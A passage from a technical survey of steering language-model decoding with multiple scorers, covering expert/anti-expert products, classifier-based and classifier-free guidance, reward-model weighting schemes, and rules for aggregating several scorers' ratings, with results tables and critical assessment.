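Here v is the correct preference, e is an error that all the scorers share, and uᵢ is an error specific to scorer i. Multiplying k scorers adds their logarithms, which gives k·v + k·e plus the sum of the individual errors. If the individual errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of k. The shared error grows in proportion to k, as the correct preference does, while the base model still counts only once.

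Multiplying correlated scorers can push the text further toward their shared error than any one of them would. For example, suppose the base model gives a sensible word six times the probability of a faulty one, but a scorer wrongly rates the faulty word three times as high. After multiplication, the sensible word is still twice as likely. Adding a second scorer with the same error makes the faulty word 1.5 times as likely as the sensible one. If the second scorer instead rates both words equally, the sensible word stays twice as likely.

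Dividing α by the number of scorers averages their log-scores and removes the extra guidance strength, but it only reduces the error they share to the level of one scorer. An experiment that compares one scorer with five at the same α changes both the number of scorers and the total guidance strength.

Scorers for different attributes need a different assumption, namely that

p(a, b | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x)

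This means that, given the text so far, knowing whether it will turn out to have attribute a doesn't help predict whether it will have attribute b. That is plausible for sentiment and topic but doubtful for politeness and non-toxicity, because an unfinished insult that turns out toxic will also turn out impolite. If two attributes nearly always occur together, multiplying their scores is close to squaring one of them, so the combination has the same problem as the duplicate expert.

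### Tests on toxicity and sentiment

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model. They fine-tuned the expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic ones. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. With α set to 2, the system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated the continuations. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25, and the continuations' perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL.

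| Method | At least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 51.8 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4 | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 |

The expert alone did little, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. In the "anti-expert only" version, the base model also served as the expert, and the text became less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast. That fits the cancelling argument, since a base model trained on web pages and an anti-expert trained on comments differ in much more than toxicity.

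Human judges confirmed the direction of the result but saw a smaller difference. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and, against each rival, rated DExperts less toxic more often than more toxic. Against plain GPT-2, the margin was only 10 percent, and the two were equally fluent. The results are compatible because the automatic measure uses the worst of 25 continuations, while the judges saw randomly chosen ones, most of which were presumably harmless under either method. The human check is especially important because Jigsaw, the Google unit that released the training comments, also develops Perspective, the automatic scorer, so the experts and Perspective may have learned some of the same mistakes.

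The experts don't need to be large or trained on much data. A pair based on the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity to 11.8 percent, slightly lower than the large pair did, at a perplexity of 38.2. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to roughly match GeDi. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada through an interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens, reducing the toxic share from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

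For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained each expert on 4,000 to 5,000 film reviews and set α to 3.2. The harder part of the test used prompts for which all 25 of plain GPT-2's continuations were negative. The figures below are for steering towards positive sentiment.

| Method | Positive after neutral prompts (%) | Positive after negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
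| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

The positive expert alone did best on negative prompts, but it tended to turn every text into one about films. Using an anti-expert to prevent this seems to reduce control somewhat, since the contrast between the two models is a weaker signal than the expert's full probabilities. Steering only away from negative text had almost no effect on these prompts, probably because most text that isn't negative is neutral.

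The held-out classifier in this test was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, so its percentages may overstate their success. Human judges also supported the ranking. When positive prompts had to be given negative continuations, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, PPLM and two other baselines in 62 to 78 percent of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. Liu and colleagues chose 3.2 because above that value, each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in sentiment control. These results were strong for 2021, on base models that are very small by current standards.

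Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, adapted the product to rewriting a toxic sentence. Their system, MaRCo, first hides each word in turn and compares the expert's and anti-expert's predictions for the gap. It measures the difference by the average of the KL divergences in both directions and masks the words where this is unusually large. It then writes a new sentence with

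softmax( z + α₁ · z⁺ − α₂ · z⁻ )

The base model receives the original sentence, and the experts receive the masked one. The separate weights allow finer tuning, but with them the shared part of the two experts' logits cancels only when α₁ equals α₂. Otherwise, a fraction α₁ − α₂ of it remains.

On a set of everyday slights from a blog about microaggressions, MaRCo lowered the average toxicity score from 0.272 to 0.141. CondBERT, which finds toxic words with a simple word-based classifier, reached 0.148, and ParaGeDi, which guides a paraphrasing model with class-conditional language models, reached 0.172. MaRCo and CondBERT scored similarly, but human judges across three datasets rated MaRCo's version less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's. CondBERT kept slightly more of the original meaning by an automatic measure. All three systems learned from the same overtly toxic comments, and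 Hallinan and colleagues conclude that language models capture subtle toxicity better. Their evidence supports this when the comparison is with a classifier that weights individual words, but a modern classifier that reads whole sentences would be a stronger competitor.

### Are expert language models harder to fool than classifiers?

A classifier learns only what separates two kinds of text, while a language model also learns which strings of words are likely. This additional knowledge could help expert language models avoid nonsense better than classifiers do, but the ratio in DExperts can cancel it, as the "superb" example shows.

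Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, make a different argument, about images. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, and an earlier method added the gradient of an image classifier at each step. Ho and Salimans point out that this can be seen as an adversarial attack on a classifier. Since the usual measures of image quality also rely on a classifier, good scores might partly reflect successful fooling. Their alternative trains one network to predict the noise both with and without the class label c, and then exaggerates the difference:

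ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance strength. No classifier gradient appears in the formula.

On small ImageNet pictures, guidance without a classifier raised the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, from 82 with no guidance to 158 at a guidance strength of w = 0.3 and 421 at w = 4. So images can score highly on a classifier-based measure without an attack that uses classifier gradients. Strong guidance still had drawbacks. FID, which compares generated images as a group with real ones (lower is better), improved from 7.3 to 2.4 at w = 0.3 but worsened to 21.5 at w = 4, and diversity fell as guidance grew stronger.

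The argument is weaker still when applied to text. GeDi and FUDGE also don't use classifier gradients during generation, since they only reweight tokens, yet GeDi's fluency still suffers. Ho and Salimans also rely on the difference between two noise predictions generally not being the gradient of any classifier. But language models output explicit probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the ratio p(x | a) / p(x) is proportional to an implied classifier's p(a | x). Steering by that ratio can exploit the implied classifier's mistakes, as with any other classifier. Ho and Salimans warn that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model comes without guarantees, and they cite earlier work in which directly trained classifiers generally did better.

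Classifier-free guidance has since been tried on language models, with the prompt in place of the class label. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use one model with and without the prompt:

log p_new = log p(w) + γ · ( log p(w | prompt) − log p(w) )

At γ = 1, this method is ordinary prompting. It needs no extra training, because the same language model can run with or without the prompt. Giving the promptless model a "negative prompt" makes it much like an anti-expert. At γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but fell from 56.0 to 52.7 percent on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. On school arithmetic problems, moderate guidance raised accuracy. With strong guidance, the answers still had the required form, but fewer were correct. This resembles over-optimisation,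 although the method uses no separate classifier.

*Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* argues for classifiers instead. Its method, CAIF, has an existing classifier rate the 100 likeliest next tokens and samples from the best 20. It divides each token's weight by the probability that the text is toxic, whereas the usual formula multiplies by the probability that it is non-toxic. At a strength of 5, lowering the toxic probability from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies a token's weight by 100,000, compared with about 1.05 under the usual formula. In a trial on 1,000 prompts, dividing produced less toxic and more predictable text. The main comparison repeated the toxicity test of Liu and colleagues with a different held-out classifier.

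| Method | At least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 43.1 | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 11.2 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 7.5 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, sampling from 20 tokens | 6.4 | 20.2 |
| CAIF | 3.3 | 15.0 |

CAIF has the best figures in both columns, but much of its lead in perplexity comes from sampling. Restricting DExperts to 20 tokens closes about 12 points of the 17-point gap. CAIF's perplexity is also far below that of unsteered GPT-2, which good steering alone is unlikely to explain. On the most toxic prompts, DExperts has lower toxicity than CAIF but much higher perplexity.

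No human judges took part, though some of the published samples suggest they were needed. At a strength of 10, the prompt "Her death was first" produced a continuation saying her death was "celebrated widely nationwide thanks to her remarkable accomplishments in science and public service". The sentence is grammatical and upbeat, so it would score well on perplexity and sentiment even though it makes little sense to celebrate a death for those reasons.

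*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) instead uses a classifier during training. It tunes a soft prompt of about ten artificial tokens for GPT-2 Large. At each position, the classifier rates the base model's most likely candidate tokens. Training makes highly rated candidates more probable and, through an "unlikelihood" term, poorly rated ones less probable. For comparison, Zhang and Song also tested an ordinary classifier that reweights tokens during generation. These are the results for steering towards positive sentiment.

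| Method | Positive after neutral prompts (%) | Positive after negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 60.6 |
| Classifier during generation | 96.9 | 56.0 | 228.8 |
| DisCup without the unlikelihood term | 91.6 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| DisCup | 95.0 | 65.0 | 48.7 |

DisCup clearly beats DExperts on negative prompts, and human judges rated it higher for sentiment (7.8 against 5.8) and slightly higher for fluency. However, the two methods differ in both the kind of scorer and the stage at which it acts. When the classifier acts during generation, as the experts do, it gives better control than DExperts but far worse text. The gain from the unlikelihood term suggests that examples of what to avoid help a classifier-based method, much as the anti-expert helps DExperts.

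The two papers that favour classifiers report very different results from using one during generation. On toxicity, CAIF's text had a perplexity of 15, while Zhang and Song's reference system reached 355. They measured perplexity with different sizes of GPT-2, but that can't explain so large a gap. Sampling and guidance settings are a more likely cause, so it is hard to attribute the wins and losses above to either kind of scorer. The headline results also leave out the guiding scorer's own ratings, so they don't show how often either kind gave good ratings to text that lacked the desired attribute. To find out, someone would have to train an expert pair and a classifier of similar size on the same texts, sample from both in the same way, and compare each one's ratings with human readers' ratings.

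## How are several discriminators combined in one decoding objective?

The simplest way to combine several scorers is to add their outputs to the base model's log-probability, each with its own weight. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, used such an objective to continue novels and hotel reviews:

f(x, y) = log p(y | x) + λ₁ · s₁(x, y) + λ₂ · s₂(x, y) + …

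Here x is the opening, y is a candidate continuation, each s is a discriminator's score and each λ is its weight. When the scores are log-probabilities, the objective is the logarithm of a product of experts. The base model was a recurrent network, a common design before transformers. Its phrases were fluent, but over several sentences its text tended to become repetitive, contradictory and generic.

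### Four scorers for better writing

Holtzman and colleagues trained four discriminators against these faults, loosely following the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice on how people cooperate in conversation.

| Scorer | What it reads | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | How similar each word is to the words just before it | Human continuations | The base model's continuations |
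| Style | Which words occur, in any order | Human continuations | The base model's continuations |
| Relevance | The opening and the continuation | The true continuation | Human continuations of other openings |
| Entailment | Pairs of sentences | Unrelated or merely compatible pairs | Pairs in which one sentence implies or contradicts the other |

The bad examples a scorer is trained on largely determine which faults it can detect. The relevance scorer's bad examples are well-written sentences in the wrong place, so it learns little about garbled text. The entailment scorer compares the latest sentence with every earlier one and uses the worst result, so it penalises a sentence that contradicts or restates any earlier one.

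The search keeps ten partial continuations at a time. It extends each with the base model's ten most likely next words, rates all 100 with the full objective and samples ten to keep. Holtzman and colleagues found that letting the base model search alone and rescoring its best candidates at the end worked less well, because those candidates were too similar. Since the discriminators have to score unfinished text during the search, the researchers trained three of them on truncated continuations. The entailment scorer runs only at the end of each sentence, because the last few words can easily reverse what a sentence implies.

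The weights start out equal and change during training. After each generated continuation, a gradient step reduces the squared difference between the objective's values for the human and the generated text. For scorer k, the change in weight is proportional to

( f(generated) − f(human) ) · ( s_k(human) − s_k(generated) )

The search favours high totals, so the first bracket will usually be positive. The weight then rises if scorer k rates the human text higher and falls if it rates the generated text higher. A scorer that inflates its ratings of generated text therefore loses influence, which modestly limits over-optimisation. But the comparison requires a suitable human continuation, which may not exist when the aim is to add an attribute that the original text lacks.

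For each type of text, crowd workers compared 100 pairs of continuations, with three workers per pair. The table gives the percentages of votes for the first and second text in each comparison. The remaining votes were ties.

| Comparison | Novels (BookCorpus) | Hotel reviews (TripAdvisor) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system against base model | 47 to 32 | 47 to 34 |
| Full system against human text | 53 to 29 | 25 to 57 |
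| Base model against human text | 41 to 52 | 38 to 52 |

The way the texts were judged probably contributed to the win over real novels. Holtzman and colleagues note that the true continuations were often surprising and referred to earlier parts of the book, and that it was hard to get crowd workers to spend much time on a text. On hotel reviews, the full system beat the base model by 13 points, yet it lost to human text by 32 points while the base model lost by only 14. No single scale of quality would produce all three results, so the 13-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks.

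Holtzman and colleagues also tested each scorer alone against the base model on hotel reviews. The rating scale ran from −2 to 2, and a positive rating meant that the rater preferred the version with the scorer.

| Scorers used | Repetition | Contradiction | Relevance | Clarity | Overall votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +0.63 | +0.30 | +0.37 | +0.42 | 50 to 27 |
| Entailment | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.10 | 39 to 41 |
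| Relevance | −0.19 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 36 to 42 |
| Style | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.16 | 38 to 38 |
| All four | +0.23 | −0.02 | +0.19 | −0.03 | 47 to 34 |

The repetition scorer alone did better than all four scorers together on every criterion. It even reduced contradictions more than the entailment scorer, which was meant to prevent them. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the entailment scorer did poorly because it was trained on a different kind of text and its score changes only at the end of a sentence. With about 300 votes per row, small differences mean little, but the results give no evidence that the other three scorers added to the gain from the repetition scorer. Adding a scorer can also make the output worse, because the search has to give up some text that one scorer rates highly to satisfy another.

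### Adding predictions about unfinished text

Yang and Klein use much the same sum in FUDGE, one token at a time:

log p(next token | text so far) + Σ log p(aₖ | text so far, next token)

Each attribute aₖ has its own predictor, and all the weights are 1, which again assumes that the attributes are conditionally independent. In the poetry task described earlier, FUDGE completed 44 percent of couplets correctly, compared with 21 percent for a single model fine-tuned for metre, rhyme and sentence ending together. PPLM, with separate predictors for the same requirements, completed none correctly because its predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor. They take the base model's last hidden layer as input, whereas FUDGE's take the text itself.

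Control improved, but grammar got worse. A held-out classifier's average probability that a line was grammatical fell from 0.52 for the base model to 0.44 with steering. None of the three predictors rated grammar, so only the base model's probabilities favored grammatical lines.

Simple addition can also demand too much. For topic control, Yang and Klein started from a list of words typical of the topic and trained a predictor of whether a given word would appear later in the text. Adding the log-probabilities for all N words would ask for a text that contains every one of them. They wanted about four, so they imagined drawing four words at random and requiring only those. Each word has a 4/N chance of being drawn, so the expected sum is

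(4/N) · Σ log p(word j appears later | text so far, next token)

A cruder method, which added a fixed bonus to the listed words, often repeated the list. Human judges found 49 percent of its texts on topic and rated their fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 75 percent and 4.2 for FUDGE. The repetitive texts still had slightly better perplexity than the base model's own, so perplexity did not reveal the problem. In a separate comparison, judges found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45 percent of PPLM's, with similar fluency.

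### Editing a text by proposal and acceptance

FUDGE needs predictors that can handle fragments. *Mix and Match* avoids this by starting from a complete sequence and changing it one token at a time. Its objective is an "energy", a total penalty in which lower is better:

E(X) = α₁ · E₁(X) + α₂ · E₂(X) + …, with p(X) ∝ exp(−E(X))

One term measures fluency with BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Another is the negative log-probability that a classifier assigns to the wanted attribute. When the task is to revise an existing sentence, a further term counts the tokens that differ from the original, and an optional one measures the change in meaning. The weights α are set by hand.

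Each step hides one token at random, and BERT proposes a replacement. The system accepts the new text X′ with probability

min( 1, exp(E(X) − E(X′)) · q(old token) / q(new token) )

where q is BERT's probability for a token in that position. Suppose BERT gives the old word 0.3 and the proposed word 0.2. If the change lowers the energy by 1, the second expression is 2.72 · 1.5, or about 4, so the system always accepts. If the change raises the energy by 2, the expression is about 0.2, so the system accepts one time in five. Occasionally accepting a worse text lets the search escape from a sentence that no single replacement would improve. Dividing by q(new token) corrects for BERT's habit of proposing common words more often.

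This method changed a description of a restaurant's service from "among the worst" to "among the finest" by replacing one word. It took eight seconds to generate a 20-token text, compared with 0.4 seconds for FUDGE and 16 seconds for PPLM.

The table gives sentiment accuracy under the guiding classifier and an external one.

| Text | Guiding classifier (%) | External classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
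| New text, 12 tokens | 94.3 | 65.1 |
| New text, 20 tokens | 96.3 | 65.9 |
| New text, 50 tokens | 93.8 | 68.6 |
| PPLM's text, 20 tokens | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Revised reviews, more weight on sentiment | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Revised reviews, more weight on similarity | 94.7 | 82.9 |
| Reviews revised by people | 83.7 | 85.6 |

For new text at 20 tokens, the guiding and external classifiers differ by about 30 points, and the external figure is only 16 points above chance. The search does not account for all of this gap, because the two classifiers also differ by 17 points on PPLM's text, which the guiding classifier, taken from *Mix and Match*'s own energy, apparently did not influence. Both classifiers were trained on reviews, so they may well disagree about the many prompts on subjects such as a country or a lake. The search may have added the remaining 13 points or so by selecting texts the guiding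 classifier overrates.

The revised reviews give a cleaner comparison because they resemble the training data. The two classifiers score the human revisions almost equally, but the guiding classifier scores the system's revisions 8 to 12 points higher than the external classifier does. Stronger guidance still helped here, since putting more weight on sentiment also raised accuracy under the external classifier.

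Fluency scores also depended on the model used to measure them. At 20 tokens, *Mix and Match*'s text scored as more fluent than PPLM's under BERT but less fluent under GPT-2, with a perplexity of 167 against PPLM's 61. *Mix and Match* had used BERT to guide generation, while PPLM had generated its text with GPT-2. Human judges preferred *Mix and Match*'s text in 63 percent of comparisons at 20 tokens, but slightly preferred PPLM's at 50.

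### What a fluency scorer can and cannot catch

All these systems pair an attribute scorer with a component that rates a different aspect of the text. To see what this protects against, suppose a sentiment scorer and a fluency scorer rate three texts about a film.

| Text | Sentiment | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| "Superb superb superb" | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
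| "Superb, two hours I'll never get back" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.873 |

On sentiment alone, the string of "superb"s ranks first. Adding the fluency score eliminates it, but the sarcastic complaint then ranks first, because the sentiment scorer misclassifies it as praise. Neither a higher fluency weight nor a relevance scorer would fix this, since the complaint and the honest praise are equally fluent and both about the film. Correcting the error requires another source of evidence about sentiment.

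A fluency scorer helps the sentiment scorer indirectly by keeping the search among ordinary sentences, like those the sentiment scorer was trained on, where it makes fewer mistakes. The results from *Mix and Match* suggest that this help is limited. Its energy included a fluency term throughout, and judges often preferred its text, but a large gap remained between the guiding and external classifiers.

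Yang and Klein's translation experiment shows that steering toward one requirement can sacrifice another if no part of the system enforces it. The goal was to translate informal Spanish conversations into formal English. A pipeline that translated first and then rewrote the English in a formal style, without seeing the Spanish, reached an average formality of 0.97, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 22.0 to 9.6. FUDGE combined a formality predictor with the translation model's probabilities, which still depended on the Spanish. Formality rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but BLEU was 22.2.

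One experiment in *Mix and Match* added a second scorer for the same attribute, agency. The task was to rewrite sentences so that characters act rather than wish or wait. One scorer was a trained classifier, and the other counted verbs from a list.

| Scorers in the energy | Success by classifier (%) | Success by verb list (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96.5 | 69.0 | 211 |
| Verb list | 23.1 | 86.0 | 232 |
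| Both | 90.2 | 89.4 | 262 |

When only the verb list guided the system, its output mostly failed the classifier's test. With the list and the classifier together, the output satisfied each about nine times in ten, though perplexity got somewhat worse. This is encouraging because the text had to meet two rather different tests of agency. But the last row has no held-out scorer, so it can't show whether readers would have agreed. One published revision, from "whitney is going to fail her test" to "whitney is set to get her test", was not much of an improvement.

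### Reward models and the user's weights

Recent systems take most of their scores from reward models, which typically learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, combine several of them at every token:

p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · exp( β · Σ λₘ · Vₘ )

Vₘ comes from a small value model that predicts the reward the finished answer will get for objective m, much as FUDGE's predictors do for an attribute. The user chooses the weights λₘ, which add up to 1, and β sets the overall guidance strength. Adding an objective therefore divides the same total guidance among more value models, whereas each new predictor in FUDGE adds to the total. To save time, the system scores only the base model's most likely tokens.

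Carleton and colleagues first train each value model on the base model's answers, then on answers from the steered model, for up to four rounds in the Llama experiments. The later rounds train the value models on the high-reward text that steering produces, so they are less likely to misjudge it because it is unfamiliar. But the training labels still come from the original reward models, so the value models also learn any mistakes in those labels.

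Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with Llama 2. When scored by the same reward models that had supplied its guidance, MAVIS achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and MOD. Both of these methods fine-tune a separate model for each objective, then Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters, while MOD mixes their outputs. As a separate check, they had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compare answers to 100 prompts, with equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, MAVIS won 67.5 percent of comparisons against Rewarded Soups and 56.5 percent against MOD, but only 35.5 percent against MOODPO, a model fine-tuned to follow weights stated in the prompt.

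Against PARM, which uses one larger value model for all objectives, MAVIS won 52 percent of comparisons, close to chance. Its rewards were 36 percent higher than PARM's for helpfulness and 22 percent higher for harmlessness when the weights favoured a single objective. The two results come from different weights, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating higher guiding rewards as evidence of better output.

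### Equal weights with unequal effects

Objectives often conflict. For example, the surest way to be harmless is to refuse every request, but that doesn't help the person asking. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) shows this conflict with Rewarded Soups. When harmlessness had all the weight, a language model acting as judge rated the answers 0.998 for safety but only 0.41 for quality, and the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty was 0.54. Splitting the weight equally between harmlessness and helpfulness raised the mean to 0.76 because, as with fluency and sentiment, the second scorer penalized answers that satisfied only the first.

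Choosing the weights is hard because a scorer's influence also depends on how widely its ratings vary. If one scorer's ratings of the candidates range from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, then with equal weights the first determines nearly every choice. Karmakar and colleagues show that a scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its ratings. Their three scorers had typical standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculate that with equal weights, honesty would have had 9 percent of the influence instead of a third.

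Karmakar and colleagues address this by subtracting the mean of each scorer's ratings for the current candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. Switching this off lowered the judge's rating from 0.66 to 0.41 for honesty and from 0.79 to 0.60 for quality, but left safety almost unchanged, as would be expected if harmlessness had dominated the selection. However, the same switch also removed the normalisation between the scorers and another part of the selection rule, and they acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

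In the full system, a small language model writes seven drafts of the next step in an answer. The three scorers rate the drafts, and the system compares the drafts in pairs, with a fluency score counting for half of each comparison. The harmonic mean was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the larger base model on which the scorers run. Some of that gain may be due to the small drafting model, which writes all the text and which Karmakar and colleagues did not test alone. Changing the weights had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty rating of 0.65, lower than the 0.69 of several mixed settings. Normalisation gives each scorer its intended influence over the choice, but that doesn't help much if all seven drafts are about equally honest. Scoring also cuts the speed from 24.5 tokens per second to 2.1.

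### Raising the worst-off objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do without fixed weights. Their method, RMOD, looks for the steered distribution π that does best under the least favourable weights w:

max over π, min over w:  λ · Σ w_g · V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ p)

V_g is the predicted reward for objective g, and λ is the guidance strength. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher plain average, 0.55 to 0.50. Safety is the weaker objective overall, so RMOD shifts weight to it and picks the second candidate.

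Scoring every token would be slow, so RMOD has the base model write 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. Value models predict every block's final reward for each objective. The objectives start with equal weights, and repeated small updates shift weight towards the one with the lowest predicted rewards. RMOD then keeps the block with the highest weighted total and moves on to the next 16 tokens. Raising λ takes the weights from nearly equal to almost entirely on one objective. The reward models need comparable scales, because otherwise an objective may gain weight only because its scorer gives low numbers.

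Son and colleagues tested RMOD with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and an answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower rating of the base model's answer. RMOD won 59.1 percent of the time, and decoding with equal weights won 57.6 percent. If this test used the full set of 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When answers were scored with the reward models that guided decoding, RMOD's lead over some rivals was much larger, up to 20 percent. Recomputing the weights added less than 5 percent to the running time, but writing and scoring 16 candidates made both methods about ten times slower than the base model.

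Son and colleagues also tested RMOD with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion. The lowest reward fell as they added more values, but it stayed higher than with equal weights.

A worst-case rule also limits over-optimisation of a faulty scorer. If a sentiment score is wrongly high, it won't be the lowest, so the weight moves to another objective and the search pushes sentiment less. The error remains uncorrected, though, because no other scorer in such a system rates sentiment.

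## How should several scores for the same attribute be merged?

When three sentiment scorers rate the same draft, a steering system must combine their scores into one number before it can rank drafts or reweight tokens. The formula for combining them is called the aggregation rule. Each rule handles a different kind of scorer error, so choosing one means making an assumption about which errors the scorers will make.

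| Rule | Merged score | Works well if |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | The sum divided by the number of scorers | Errors are modest and point in different directions |
| Geometric mean | The exponential of the average log-score | Low scores are more trustworthy than high ones |
| Median | The middle score | Fewer than half of the scorers fail on the same text |
| Minimum | The lowest score | At least one scorer doesn't overrate the text |
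| Mean minus standard deviation | Mean − λ · standard deviation | Overrated texts make the scorers disagree |
| Fitted weights | A weighted mean, with weights set from past errors | Future errors follow the same pattern as past ones |

### Three scorers and three drafts

Suppose draft X contains many superlatives, which scorer 1 scores too highly. Draft Y is mildly but clearly positive. Draft Z is a sarcastic complaint that all three scorers wrongly score as praise. In the last row, λ is 1.

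| | Draft X | Draft Y | Draft Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Scorer 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The mean and the median rank X above Y, and the other three rules do the opposite. All five rank Z highest.

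Averaging divides one scorer's mistake by the number of scorers. Here that isn't quite enough for Y to win, although it would have won if scorer 1 had given X 0.92 instead of 0.99. Coste, Anwar and colleagues warn in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that a search can exploit the mean if even one scorer overrates a text. The mean has a good record on ordinary inputs. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites a comparison by Kittler and colleagues, who found that adding the scores worked best and attributed this to the sum's low sensitivity to errors in individual scores.

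The median does not depend on how far the outer scores lie from the middle one. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) describes it as a more robust alternative to the mean for that reason. In the example, the median discards scorer 1's inflated 0.99, but it also discards the warning in scorer 3's 0.45. It selects X only because scorer 2 rates X at 0.75.

Low scores weigh heavily in a geometric mean, as they do in a product of experts. A single score of zero makes the result zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a veto.

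The logarithmic pool, a closely related rule used for combining forecasts, gives the opposite answer. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the means to add up to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For draft X, the geometric means are 0.69 for "positive" and 0.11 for "not positive", which rescale to 0.86 for "positive". Draft Y stays at 0.71, so X ranks higher. This happens because the veto applies to both outcomes: Scorer 1's 0.99 for "positive" is also a 0.01 for "not positive", which sharply lowers the geometric mean for "not positive".

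*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for scorers that rate different attributes. An answer with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 of being good on two attributes has the same total log-odds as an answer with 0.9 on both. Adding log-probabilities instead favors the balanced answer, whose product of probabilities is 1.8 times as large. The arithmetic is the same when both scorers rate one attribute. Multiplying several expert and anti-expert ratios, the untested extension of DExperts, adds log-odds, while multiplying classifier probabilities adds log-probabilities. One overconfident member should therefore dominate an ensemble of expert pairs more easily than an ensemble of classifiers.

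Taking the minimum avoids overrating a text as long as at least one scorer doesn't overrate it, and Coste and colleagues note that this method has no parameter to tune. RMOD, in the previous section, also works to raise the lowest score, but its scores belong to different objectives, so the lowest one shows which requirement the text meets least well. Here the lowest score is just the lowest of several estimates of how well the text meets the same requirement.

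Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the merged score when the individual scores disagree, since disagreement may mean they are unreliable. In the example, Y wins for any λ above about 0.1. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead, which is smaller than the standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1, so λ would have to be above 0.41 for Y to win.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, give a statistical reason for such a penalty. The mean minus a suitable multiple of the standard deviation is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average rating very probably exceeds. For K drafts with n ratings each, the multiple is proportional to

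√( ln(K/δ) / n )

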